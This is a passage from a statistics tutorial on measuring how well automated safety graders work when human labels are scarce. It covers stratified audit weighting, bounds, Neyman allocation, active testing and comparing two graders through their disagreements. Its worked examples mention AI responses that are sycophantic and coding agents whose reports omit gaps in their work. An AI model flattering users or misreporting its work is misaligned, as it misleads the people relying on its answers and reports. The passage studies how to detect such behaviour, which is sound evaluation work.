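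Two graders labelled every response. GPT-5.2 flagged 120 as sycophantic and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 634, a total of 754 flags. They disagreed on 530 responses. If one grader flagged the response and the other passed it in each of those cases, the remaining 224 flags belong to 112 responses that both graders flagged. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Claude flags | Claude passes | Total |
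|---|---|---|---|
| GPT flags | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| GPT passes | 522 | 3,887 | 4,409 |
| Total | 634 | 3,895 | 4,529 |

The researchers judged 520 of the 530 disagreements sycophantic and overturned 10 of the agreements they audited. Both graders had passed all 98 usable cases in the audit, so each case represents about 40 of the 3,887 responses that both graders passed (3,887 / 98).

| Group | Responses | Labelled by people | Found sycophantic | Weight | Estimated sycophantic |
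|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders disagreed | 530 | 530 | 520 | 1 | 520 |
| Both passed | 3,887 | 98 | 10 | 39.7 | 397 |
| Both flagged | 112 | none | – | – | 112 (assumed) |
| Total | 4,529 | 628 | 530 | | 1,029 |

The weighted rate is 1,029 out of 4,529, or 23%. The reported rate is lower because the researchers replaced the graders' verdict with the human label only where they had one. This corrects the 10 errors they found but leaves about 387 similar errors among the responses they did not audit. The paper does warn that disagreement between graders understates how unreliable the labels are, and that readers should interpret its rates alongside the audit.

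The more sensitive grader, Claude, looks much worse after weighting. It passed only 8 of the 530 disagreements, so it must have caught between 512 and 520 of the 520 sycophantic ones. With the 112 responses that both graders flagged, it made between 624 and 632 correct flags.

| | Disagreements only | Each human label counted once | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are sycophantic | 98% | 14% | 23% |
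| Claude's sensitivity | 98–100% | 97–98% | 61% |
| Claude's F1 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.75–0.76 |
| GPT's sensitivity | 0–2% | 17–19% | 11–12% |

Claude's precision is still about 99%, because the missed cases are all responses it passed. Claude remains more than five times as sensitive as GPT. The audit therefore supports the researchers' view that GPT was far too lenient, but it shows that Claude missed about two in five sycophantic responses.

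These estimates are uncertain because they depend on 98 audited responses. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 98 is 5.6% to 17.8%, which would mean between 219 and 691 missed cases. The overall rate could then be from 19% to 29%, and Claude's sensitivity from about 47% to 74%. Even an overall rate of 19% is well above 14%.

The paper describes the audit inconsistently, in one place as a random sample of all agreements and in another as a sample of responses that both graders passed. This makes little difference, because if the sample came from all 3,999 agreements, each audited response would stand for 41 others instead of 40, and the rate would still be 23%. The derived counts may also be off by a few, since adding the 112, the 520 and the 10 gives 642 sycophantic responses, whereas the paper's breakdown by subject adds up to 639. Some disagreements may have been about the type of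 sycophancy rather than whether there was any.

The labels are a bigger concern. The paper's two authors supplied the labels, settling the disagreements by discussion and siding with the stricter verdict in 98% of them. If they were too strict and only 5 of the 10 overturned responses were really sycophantic, the weighted rate would be 18%.

The audit is also too small to compare the two tutors, whose reported rates are 14.2% and 14.0%. Each tutor wrote about half of the responses that both graders passed. If the audit covered both tutors equally and 7 of the 10 overturned responses came from one tutor, their weighted rates would differ by about seven points.

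### The price of heavy weights

Weighting removes the bias from enrichment, but it makes the results depend on a few heavily weighted cases. In the example of 10,000 outputs, the enriched set has only one harmful clear output, and that output appears in 32% of the weighted pairs. If it had scored above only half of the harmless outputs, the weighted AUROC would have been 0.80 instead of 0.958. If the grader had missed it at the chosen threshold, F1 would have been 0.37 instead of 0.58. A random sample of 100 clear outputs would contain no harmful ones more than a third of the time.

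Survey researchers summarise this loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of randomly sampled cases that would give about the same precision. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple formula:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of labels. For the enriched set of 500 outputs, it is 10,000² / 903,125, or about 111. For the 628 human labels in the sycophancy study, it is about 126.

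Kish's formula assumes that results vary by the same amount in every stratum, so it can underestimate the effective sample size. In the sycophancy study, people labelled every disagreement, so all the sampling error in the overall rate comes from the 98 audited responses. A direct calculation gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, about the same as for a random sample of 255 responses, rather than the 126 given by Kish's formula. Even so, a random sample would have estimated the rate equally well with fewer than half as many labels as the study used.

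Some audits check too few cases for weighting to help much. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked three automated graders on ten cases each: four the grader had flagged, three it had passed and three borderline ones. The study weights precision and recall by the size of each stratum. But even if a grader is right about all three passed cases, it could still, at the 95% confidence level, be wrong about up to 63% of such cases. The study acknowledges that these checks can detect only substantial errors and can't put a tight limit on the error rate.

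Confidence intervals have to reflect the sampling design too. The bootstrap, a common way to calculate them, repeatedly resamples the labelled cases and recalculates the score. In simulations by Iparragirre and colleagues, a bootstrap that ignored how the sample was drawn tended to make the intervals for AUROC too narrow. Versions that resampled within each stratum came close to the intended 95% coverage. When the team has sampled whole groups, such as every response in a conversation, these versions also keep each group together. But no bootstrap can reveal kinds of error that are missing from the sample. If the audit had found no sycophancy in 98 responses, no resample would contain any either, although a true rate of 3% would still be plausible.

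Heavy weights also magnify labelling mistakes. Suppose people mislabel 1% of the clear outputs. That is about one mistake among the 100 labelled, most likely a harmless output labelled harmful. With a weight of 95, it would add 95 harmful outputs to the estimate, as many as the single truly harmful output among them. Contested cases are harder to label, but each mistake there counts for only 1.25 outputs. A team with money for second opinions should therefore spend some of it on the heavily weighted cases. To avoid the bias of discrepant analysis, it should choose those cases without regard to whether the grader agreed with the first label.

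Predictions of whether the model is right can sometimes reduce the noise. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) describes a difference estimator for accuracy. The estimator averages predictions of how likely the model is to be right about each case, labelled or not, then uses the weighted labels to estimate the error in that average and subtracts it. The result is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In tests on image classifiers, the method was often more precise than a plain average from a random sample, but it added little precision when the sample was already stratified.

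### When weighting fails

Weights correct only for the way the team chose its labels. They are wrong, or impossible to calculate, in several common situations.

If a team never intended to sample a stratum, its cases have an inclusion probability of zero, and their weight, one divided by that probability, is undefined. Fogliato and colleagues therefore require every case to have some chance of selection. If a team labels only disagreements, weighting can't recover the metrics for all traffic, however many labels the team collects.

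When a team picks outputs by hand, the problem is harder to notice, because the team can still calculate weights by dividing the size of each stratum by the number of labels in it. As with the Begg-Greenes correction, these weights are valid only if the labelled outputs resemble the rest of their stratum. The audit of emergent misalignment probably fails this condition, because its author favoured responses that looked suspicious. Weighting its labels would probably overstate how much harm the graders missed.

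Estimating the unknown selection probabilities from recorded information works only if that information explains the selection. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of models that predict heart problems, tested this in a simulation. A patient's chance of being tested, and so of having a known outcome, depended on one recorded factor and one hidden factor. A model trained on the tested patients ranked people in the wrong order. Weights based only on the recorded factor made no difference. Weights based on the true probabilities, which included the hidden factor, restored a useful ranking, with an AUROC of 0.638. The simulation used weights for training rather than evaluation, but evaluation weights rely on the same assumption.

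Traffic can also change after the team draws its sample. If only the sizes of the strata have changed, the team can recount them without any new human labels. If contested outputs grow from 5% to 20% of the traffic in the example, the weights become 2,000 / 400 = 5 for contested outputs and 8,000 / 100 = 80 for clear ones. The weighted AUROC is then 0.912, which matches the earlier calculation for that mix.

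When there are no clear strata, *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) uses inverse-odds weights. It weights each labelled case by the estimated odds that a case with the same features comes from the new population rather than the labelled one. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) similarly reweights specificity and AUROC to describe a different population of patients.

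None of these methods can correct for a change within a stratum. If a new kind of attack produces harmful outputs that both graders confidently pass, the clear stratum will contain more of them, but the team can't detect the increase from the old labels and the new counts. It would need fresh labels from that stratum.

### Bounds for an unlabelled stratum

A team with no labels in a stratum can still calculate the lowest and highest scores that its data allow. In the sycophancy study, the estimate of 23% assumed that all 112 responses flagged by both graders were sycophantic. If none were, the rate would be 20%, so the missing labels matter little. Labels matter much more for the 3,887 responses that both graders passed. If nobody had audited them, the rate could have been anywhere from 14% to almost 100%. The reported 14.1% is therefore close to the bottom of that range.

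Bounds on a grader's sensitivity also use its verdicts in the unlabelled stratum. Let TP and FN be the weighted true positives and missed harms in the labelled strata, and let F and P be the numbers of unlabelled outputs that the grader flagged and passed. Sensitivity is lowest if every unlabelled flag is a false alarm and every unlabelled pass is a missed harm. It is highest if the grader is right about all of them:

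lowest sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN + P)

highest sensitivity = (TP + F) / (TP + F + FN)

Suppose the team in the example had labelled only contested outputs. The weighted counts for that stratum are 120 true positives, 80 missed harms and 135 false alarms. The grader flags 190 of the 9,500 clear outputs and passes 9,310. The first row of the table uses the formulas unchanged. The other rows apply a limit to how many of the passed clear outputs could be harmful.

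| Most that could be harmful among passed clear outputs | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1–79% | 0.02–0.74 |
| 1% | 41–79% | 0.33–0.74 |
| 0.1% | 57–79% | 0.37–0.74 |

The weighted estimates that used labels from both strata, 73% and 0.58, fall inside every range. The ranges in the first row are useless in practice, and those in the other two rows are only as reliable as the assumed limit.

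A team can replace the assumption by labelling a modest number of outputs. Labelling the 190 flagged clear outputs would show that 95 are harmful. Together with the 1% limit, that would narrow the range for sensitivity to 55–73%. To support the limit, the team could label 299 random outputs from the 9,310 that the grader passed. If none were harmful, the team could be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the 9,310 are.

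The grader has already scored every output, which can narrow the bounds on AUROC. If at most 1% of the clear outputs are harmful, the team knows almost exactly how often a contested harmful output scores above a clear harmless one, and these pairs make up about two-thirds of all harmful-harmless pairs. The main uncertainty is how the few harmful clear outputs score. If they have the lowest scores among the clear outputs, AUROC would be about 0.63, and if they have the highest, it would be about 0.96.

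Another option is to report several scenarios instead of a single weighted estimate. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of gaps in coding agents' reports of their work, had people recheck a stratified sample of an automated grader's verdicts. The raters differed in how readily they accepted an answer as fully supported, so the study recalculated its main result with several rates of correction. It describes these as sensitivity calculations rather than population estimates.

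## Which outputs should be labelled when labels are scarce?

Weighting can correct for any sampling plan that gives every output a known chance of selection, but some plans give much more precise results than others for the same number of labels. The best plans give doubtful outputs a higher chance of selection. Most of the labels may still go to outputs that look clear, because there are so many of them.

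### Training a grader and measuring one

Much of the research on choosing cases to label is about training models, where it is called active learning. A label tends to improve a model most when the model is uncertain about the case and more data would reduce that uncertainty. Ferrao and colleagues used a similar idea to select prompts with mid-range scores.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, explain why rules for choosing which cases to label for training don't suit measurement. Training rules often avoid cases whose labels are inherently noisy, since a model can learn little from them. But a grader gets some of those cases wrong too, and an estimate of its accuracy has to include them. A biased estimate of error can help during training, because it partly cancels a bias that training introduces, but it makes a measurement wrong. When Kossen and colleagues tried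 a selection rule popular for training, it estimated a classifier's error less precisely than a simple rule that favoured cases on which the classifier was unsure.

### Neyman allocation

Suppose a team can label 500 outputs to estimate how often a grader is wrong. The pool contains 9,500 clear outputs, on which the grader's error rate is 0.5%, and 500 contested ones, on which it is 40%. The grader therefore makes about 48 errors on clear outputs and 200 on contested ones, an overall error rate of about 2.5%.

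Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is the division of labels between strata that minimises sampling error:

labels in stratum h ∝ Nₕ √(eₕ(1 − eₕ))

Here Nₕ is the number of outputs in the stratum and eₕ is the error rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result, which is 0.0705 for clear outputs and 0.490 for contested ones. Multiplying by the stratum sizes gives 9,500 × 0.0705 ≈ 670 for clear outputs and 500 × 0.490 = 245 for contested ones, so about 73% of the labels should go to the clear outputs. A contested output is about seven times as likely to get a label as a clear one, but there are 19 times as many clear ones.

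| Plan for 500 labels | Clear | Contested | Standard error of the error rate | Random labels with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 475 | about 25 | 0.69 points | 500 |
| Strata sampled in proportion to size | 475 | 25 | 0.58 points | 720 |
| Neyman allocation | 366 | 134 | 0.41 points | 1,440 |
| Enriched set from earlier sections | 100 | 400 | 0.68 points | 520 |

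(These figures ignore a small correction for drawing from a finite pool.) The enriched set, with 80% of its labels on contested outputs, is hardly better than a random sample for this purpose. It measures the contested stratum very precisely, but nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels on clear outputs.

The team doesn't yet know the error rates in the formula, so it has to guess them or estimate them by labelling a small pilot sample. If the error rate on clear outputs were 0.1%, they would get 55% of the labels instead of 73%. If the team assumed that the grader never erred on clear outputs, the formula would give those outputs no labels, and the team would miss about a fifth of the errors.

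### The rule of three

A team may make that assumption after finding no errors in a pilot sample. By the rule of three, if n randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With an error rate of e, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. The minimum samples of 59 and 299 harmless cases in an earlier section came from the exact formula.

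In the example, a sample of 100 clear outputs would contain no errors 61% of the time. The team could then rule out only error rates above about 3%, or 285 errors among the 9,500 clear outputs, which is more than the grader makes on the contested ones. If the 366 clear outputs labelled under Neyman allocation also contained no errors, the limit would be about 0.8%, or 78 errors. Neither the bootstrap nor the usual standard error formula reflects this remaining uncertainty.

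### Giving each output its own probability

Strata treat every output in a group alike. Active evaluation goes further and gives each output its own chance of selection:

1. Score the pool. For every unlabelled output, predict how likely the grader's verdict is to be wrong.
2. Turn the predictions into probabilities of selection, higher for likely errors but never zero.
3. Draw outputs at random with those probabilities, and record the probability of each one drawn.
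4. Have people label them.
5. Weight each result by the inverse of its probability.

The team can update its predictions as labels come in. This differs from picking suspicious outputs by hand because the team draws outputs at random and records each one's probability of being drawn.

Kossen and colleagues call their version active testing. If a team labels M outputs from a pool of N, it estimates the average loss as

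(1/M) Σ vₘLₘ, with vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

Lₘ is the loss on the m-th output labelled. For estimating the grader's error rate, the loss is 1 if the grader was wrong and 0 if it was right. qₘ is the probability with which the team picked that output from the N − m + 1 still unlabelled. An output picked with the average chance, 1/(N − m + 1), has a weight of exactly 1. With 500 labels from a pool of 10,000, an output picked at the first step has a weight of 0.52 if its chance was twice the average and about 9.6 if its chance was a tenth of the average. At the last step, the weights are 0.5 and 10.

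The ideal probability of choosing an output to label is proportional to its expected loss. A team that knew every loss in advance would need only one label to get the exact answer, which Kossen and colleagues confirmed in an experiment. In practice, teams need a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the model being tested fails.

In tests on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler datasets and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. The choice of surrogate mattered a lot. When active testing relied on the uncertainty of the neural network being tested, which had been trained on only 250 images, it did worse than random sampling. The best surrogate was a random forest, which needs less compute and is quite a different kind of model, probably because its mistakes differed from the network's. For a safety grader,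 this suggests predicting errors with a model from another family instead of using the grader's own uncertainty.

A follow-up paper, *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022), describes two weaknesses of the weights. An output keeps the weight it got when the team drew it, so poor early predictions keep adding noise. The method also handles noisy labels poorly. Their alternative drops the weights and averages the surrogate's predicted loss over the whole pool. It was more precise in their tests but has weaker theoretical guarantees. If the surrogate had the same blind spots as the grader, the estimate would leave out the errors they cause.

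### The best rule depends on the metric

A sample designed to measure accuracy can be poor for measuring sensitivity or F1. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows how large the difference in the number of labels needed can be when one class is rare. If a grader is 98% accurate, labelling 196 random outputs is enough to measure its accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point. If its sensitivity is 80% and 1% of outputs are harmful, measuring sensitivity with the same precision requires labelling 160,000, because only the harmful outputs count.

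Marchant and Rubinstein derive the best sampling rule for a wide range of metrics. Roughly, an output's chance should depend on how far its label is likely to move the metric:

- For accuracy, only the grader's errors matter.
- For a sensitivity of S, a missed harm has an influence of S and a caught one has an influence of 1 − S. Harmless outputs have none.
- For an F1 of F, each error has an influence of F/2 and each correct flag has an influence of 1 − F. Correctly passed outputs have none.
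- For a precision of P, a false alarm has an influence of P and a correct flag has an influence of 1 − P. Passed outputs have none.

Nobody knows the label in advance, so the rule uses the square root of the expected squared influence. The next table applies this rule to the grader from the previous section, which flags 445 of 10,000 outputs with 73% sensitivity and an F1 of 0.58. The calculation assumes that each flagged output has a 50% chance of being harmful and each passed output a 1% chance.

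| Metric | Chance of selection for a flagged output, relative to a passed one | Share of labels that go to passed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7 times | 75% |
| Sensitivity | 2.6 times | 89% |
| F1 | 12 times | 63% |
| Precision | only flagged outputs selected | 0% |

A team can't estimate sensitivity from labels chosen only to estimate precision, so Marchant and Rubinstein suggest also labelling some randomly sampled outputs if the team might want other metrics later. AUROC, which is calculated from many thresholds, roughly fits the same framework.

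Marchant and Rubinstein tested the method on seven datasets. In one, which involved matching records of the same product across two catalogues, only about one pair in 1,000 was a match. On that dataset, the mean squared error of the estimated F1 was at least ten times as high with random sampling as with sampling that favoured informative pairs. Random sampling would need roughly ten times as many labels to close a gap of that size. With 5,000 labels, the precision-recall curves from random samples varied so much that they call them "essentially useless". Random sampling was competitive on datasets where the classes were more balanced.

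In 2010, Sawade and colleagues had already used importance sampling, the statistical idea behind these methods, to estimate a model's error. Kossen and colleagues point out that this version draws with replacement, so it can pick the same output twice.

### Putting predictions into the estimate

Active testing uses predictions only to choose outputs. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also use them in the estimate itself. For an average, such as the share of outputs that are harmful, they calculate

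(1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ)ξᵢ/πᵢ]

where fᵢ is the prediction for output i, Yᵢ is the human label, πᵢ is the probability of labelling it, and ξᵢ is 1 if the team labelled it and 0 if not. This has the same form as Fogliato and colleagues' difference estimator, so poor predictions add noise but no bias. The best πᵢ is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error.

Zrnic and Candès compared their method with two kinds of random sampling, one that ignored the predictions and one that used them in the estimate:

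| Quantity estimated | Labels saved, compared with random sampling without predictions | Labels saved, compared with random sampling with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | over 75% | 20–25% |

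In the first row, a task that needed 100 random labels without predictions would need about 20 with predictions, and about 15 with both predictions and active sampling. Most of the saving came from the predictions, which a team could have used with a plain random sample. Choosing cases mattered more for age and income, where 60% fewer labels were needed, so each label was as useful as about 2.5 random ones.

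Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues applied the method to texts that a language model had rated for politeness, stance or political bias in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024). They asked the model how confident it was in each rating, then used the human labels collected so far to learn how confidence related to error. This reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25% in all three settings. They also multiplied the model's ratings by a factor between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the estimate's error, so that bad ratings could be ignored.

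### When the predictions are poor

Active sampling can do worse than random sampling if the uncertainty scores are wrong. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) demonstrated this in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* with an election survey and a model trained on little data. They blend the two kinds of sampling. They use some early labels to check how well the scores predict errors, and the worse the scores do, the closer the method stays to random sampling. In theory, with enough data and a good estimate of the best blend, the result is at least as precise as either method alone.

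In that survey, the blend had a larger effective sample size than either random or active sampling. It was also tested on three text-labelling tasks, including one on misinformation, using GPT-4o's stated confidence. Sampling directly from the confidence scores often produced wide intervals, because GPT-4o was overconfident and some texts had almost no chance of being selected. The blend was almost never worse than random sampling and was sometimes much better.

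### Cheap and expensive raters

The methods above take the number of human labels as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget between a cheap rater, such as a small model, and an expensive one, such as a person. Suppose every output gets a cheap rating and a fixed share also gets an expensive one. If the cheap rating costs c times as much as the expensive one, E is its mean squared error and V is the variance of the expensive ratings, the best share is

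√(c × E / (V − E))

For example, if 10% of outputs are harmful, V is 0.09. If the grader is wrong 5% of the time and costs a hundredth as much as a person, people should label about 11% of the outputs.

The cheap rater isn't worth using if E is more than V/(1 + c). When harm is rare, even an accurate grader can fail this test. The grader in the running example is right on 97% of outputs, but only about 3% of outputs are harmful, so V is 0.029 and E is 0.031. Its yes-or-no verdicts would add more noise than they removed. Well-calibrated probabilities of harm could still help, and Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrate their cheap rater's scores before using them.

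The main test was to estimate how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's. To reach a given precision, the active method needed about 40% of the budget required when using the expensive rater alone, or about 50% on a subset containing only the easiest and hardest comparisons. Both raters were language models, so the result doesn't show a saving in human labels. On the full set of comparisons, choosing cases by uncertainty was only slightly better than sending a fixed random share to the expensive rater, because the cheap rater's estimated uncertainty varied little.

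### Drawing without replacement

Zrnic and Candès decide separately for each output whether to label it, so the total number of labels varies, and the version that updates its predictions can't return to an output it has skipped. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) instead choose each new case from the whole pool. They used the past results of thousands of language models to predict which benchmark questions a new model would get right. This gave an effective sample size up to five times that of random sampling. A team testing its first grader would have no such history, but a team that had already run many graders on the same labelled outputs might.

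That method can draw the same question twice, and excluding questions already used can make the confidence intervals invalid. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) solves this by changing the estimator. At each step, the new estimator combines the known labels, predictions for everything else, and a weighted correction from the newest label. It was more efficient than the skip-or-label method in the vast majority of tests on eight datasets, although its extra adaptivity sometimes made it do worse than simpler methods. In theory, the gain over deciding separately whether to label each output is largest when the prediction errors are mostly in the same direction, as they would be if a grader's scores were consistently too low.

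### Confident mistakes and probability floors

Any method that samples by a grader's own uncertainty is least likely to select the grader's worst mistakes, the outputs it gets confidently wrong. Kossen and colleagues saw this in an image classifier, whose own uncertainty rarely pointed to its confident errors. They found most of those errors when they used a group of similar models as the surrogate.

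The usual protection is a floor on every probability. Zrnic and Candès mix the active rule with a uniform one:

πᵢ = (1 − τ) × active probability + τ × uniform probability

When they update the predictions as labels arrive, they set τ to 0.5, so every output keeps at least half the chance that random sampling would give it. Suppose a grader confidently passes 20 harmful outputs in a pool of 10,000, and a team can label 500:

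| Chance of selection for each of the 20 | Weight if selected | Chance that the team finds none | Standard error of the estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (no floor) | 2,000 | 99% | 200 |
| 2.5% (floor with τ = 0.5) | 40 | 60% | 28 |
| 5% (random sampling) | 20 | 36% | 19 |

Without a floor, the team would almost always estimate that there were no such errors, and in rare cases it would estimate 2,000. The floor prevents the extreme weights. If the uncertainty scores are good, it also makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because fewer labels go to the outputs most likely to be errors.

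A floor doesn't solve the problem when harmful cases are very rare. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu and colleagues used τ = 0.5 on a set of 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the 95% confidence intervals from three active methods contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for random sampling. The initial model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples containing none of these 39 produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow.

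If each of those 39 had only the guaranteed minimum chance of being selected, which is half its chance under random sampling, a sample of that size would miss all of them about 61% of the time, compared with 37% for random sampling. A team should therefore check how many harmful cases its sample contains before relying on an interval.

With τ = 0.5, the floor makes about 250 of a team's 500 labels in effect a random sample of the whole pool. If those 250 contained no confidently missed harms, then by the rule of three such harms could still make up to 1.2% of the pool, or 120 of 10,000 outputs.

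## Does the grader that wins on contested cases win in use?

The grader that wins on contested cases also wins in use if the contested cases are the ones on which the two graders disagree and the team cares only about accuracy. If the team compares the graders by F1 or AUROC, or if the contested cases are ones that other graders found hard, the winner on contested cases can lose on ordinary traffic.

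### Why agreements cancel

When two yes-or-no graders give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the case adds the same amount to each one's accuracy. Any gap in accuracy therefore comes from the disagreements:

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = d × (r_A − r_B)

Here d is the share of all cases on which the graders disagree, and r_A and r_B are the shares of those disagreements on which each is right. In the earlier example, two graders made 200 and 300 mistakes on 10,000 cases. When they shared 120 of those mistakes, they disagreed on 260 cases and the better grader was right on 69% of them. The gap in accuracy is 0.026 × (0.69 − 0.31), or one percentage point. When they shared 180 mistakes, they disagreed on 140 cases and the better grader was right on 86% of them. The gap is 0.014 × (0.86 − 0.14), which is again one point.

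Labels on a random sample of disagreements show which grader is ahead, but the team also needs d to know by how much. It can find d by running both graders on ordinary traffic, which requires no human labels.

Comparing two graders takes far fewer labels if we label only cases where they disagree. If they disagree on 260 of every 10,000 cases, labelling 100 of those disagreements estimates the gap between the graders with a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points. A random sample would need about 4,500 labels for the same precision, because the graders agree on 97.4% of cases, and those cases can't show which grader is better.

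*Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2012) derives a rule for choosing which cases to label when comparing two models. For yes-or-no verdicts, if nothing is known about the likely labels, the rule reduces to sampling at random from the cases where the models disagree. In tests that included spam filters, the full method needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than sampling at random from all cases, and the simplified rule did almost as well.

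Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, used a similar idea to rank eleven image classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, they had people label only the photos, from a set of 168,000, on which the two made confident and very different predictions. This separated two classifiers with nearly identical accuracy on the standard test set. However, they scored each pair by the ratio of the two accuracies on the selected photos, which leaves out d. In the example above, that ratio would be 2.25 with 120 shared mistakes and 6 with 180, although the gap in use is one point in both cases.

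### McNemar's test

A standard significance test uses the same cancellation. Quinn McNemar introduced it in 1947 for paired comparisons. If b is the number of cases that only the first model gets right, and c is the number that only the second gets right, the usual version of the statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives two examples in which one model is 99.7% accurate and the other 99.6% on 10,000 cases. The last two columns follow from the formula.

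| Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,959 | 11 | 1 | 6.75 | 0.009 |
| 9,945 | 25 | 15 | 2.03 | 0.15 |

The accuracies are the same in both rows, but only the 11-to-1 split is strong evidence that one model is better. Deleting all the cases where the models agree would not change either result.

A given gap in accuracy between two models is easier to detect when the models agree on more cases, because their disagreements are then more one-sided. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a test with 500 cases had only about a 25% chance of detecting the expected improvement. The test would have been adequate with 2,000 cases, or if the models had agreed on 97.5% of cases.

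### A blind review of two graders' mistakes

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared two graders, JEV and GPT-6 Astra, on 990 items from three benchmarks, covering preferences between answers, difficult questions with a correct answer, and hallucinations. JEV is a cheap commercial grader that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. The paper used disagreements to check whether wrong benchmark labels explained the gap between the two graders.

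At least one grader contradicted the benchmark label on 163 items. A member of the research team judged all of them, plus a control sample of 20 items that both graders had got right, without seeing the labels or the graders' verdicts.

| Benchmark | Items | Disagreements | Reviewer sided with JEV / GPT-6 / neither | JEV's lead, benchmark labels | JEV's lead, reviewed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
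| RewardBench | 400 | 29 | 5 / 17 / 7 | −1.3 points | −3.0 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 69 | 1 / 57 / 11 | −14.6 points | −16.0 points |
| HaluEval | 240 | 10 | 2 / 8 / 0 | +0.8 points | −2.5 points |

The last column follows from the identity. On JudgeBench, for example, it is (1 − 57) / 350, or −16.0 points. On HaluEval, the review changed which grader was ahead, but both results depend on only ten disagreements.

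When the graders agree on an item, a wrong label affects both equally, so leaving most of these items unchecked does not bias the gaps between graders. It can still bias each grader's own accuracy, as in discrepant analysis. On HaluEval, the reviewer sided with the graders on 24 of the 26 items that both had got wrong according to the original labels. Correcting the labels raised JEV's accuracy from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%. But the reviewer checked only 6 of the 204 items that both had got right according to the original labels. All six labels were confirmed, which is still consistent with up to 39% of the 204 being wrong. Li and colleagues therefore describe the corrected accuracies as a sensitivity analysis.

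The review was also weaker than planned because a language model, rather than a second person, judged every item alongside the reviewer. An author settled the 39 items on which they disagreed. The model and the reviewer agreed on only 58% of RewardBench items, so the result there is less secure than the one on JudgeBench.

### What the disagreements can't settle

F1 depends on cases that the graders agree about. Suppose graders X and Y disagree on 100 outputs. X correctly flags 40 harmful ones that Y passes, and wrongly flags 60 harmless ones that Y passes. Y is right more often, so it is more accurate. If they share no mistakes, their F1 scores depend on how many other harmful outputs they both catch:

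| Harmful outputs that both catch | F1 of X | F1 of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

X's 40 extra catches make a large difference to its sensitivity if the graders share only ten catches, but they matter less than its false alarms if the graders share 500. To compare F1, a team therefore needs labels on the outputs that both graders flag and at least a rough estimate of how many harmful outputs both miss.

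When a missed harm is worse than a false alarm, cases where the graders agree still don't affect the comparison, because both graders are right or wrong together. For the cases where they disagree, the team has to count separately how many harmful and how many harmless ones each grader gets right. In this example, X is the better choice if a missed harm is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

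Two graders can also have different AUROCs while giving the same verdict on every output. Suppose one grader scores two harmful outputs 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1, which gives it an AUROC of 0.75. A second grader gives the same scores but swaps the 0.9 and the 0.6, so its AUROC is 0.50. With a threshold of 0.5, both graders flag the same two outputs.

### When other graders chose the cases

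Teams often keep a validation set after replacing the graders they used to build it. A new grader may disagree with the old ones on outputs where the old ones agreed, and nobody has labelled those outputs. Wang and colleagues therefore select new images whenever a classifier joins their competition, to compare it with each of the others. To handle several models, Sawade and colleagues mix the best sampling rules for each pair, and *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) extends their method to all pairs in a similar way.

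Without new labels, the ranking can reverse. In the invented population of 10,000 outputs, 200 of the 500 contested outputs and 95 of the 9,500 clear ones are harmful. Suppose a team now compares two new graders, A and B, which both catch all 95 of the clear harmful outputs:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity on contested outputs | 70% | 60% |
| Clear harmless outputs flagged | 3% | 0.1% |
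| F1 on contested outputs | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| F1 in all traffic | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy in all traffic | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| Balanced accuracy in all traffic | 0.88 | 0.86 |

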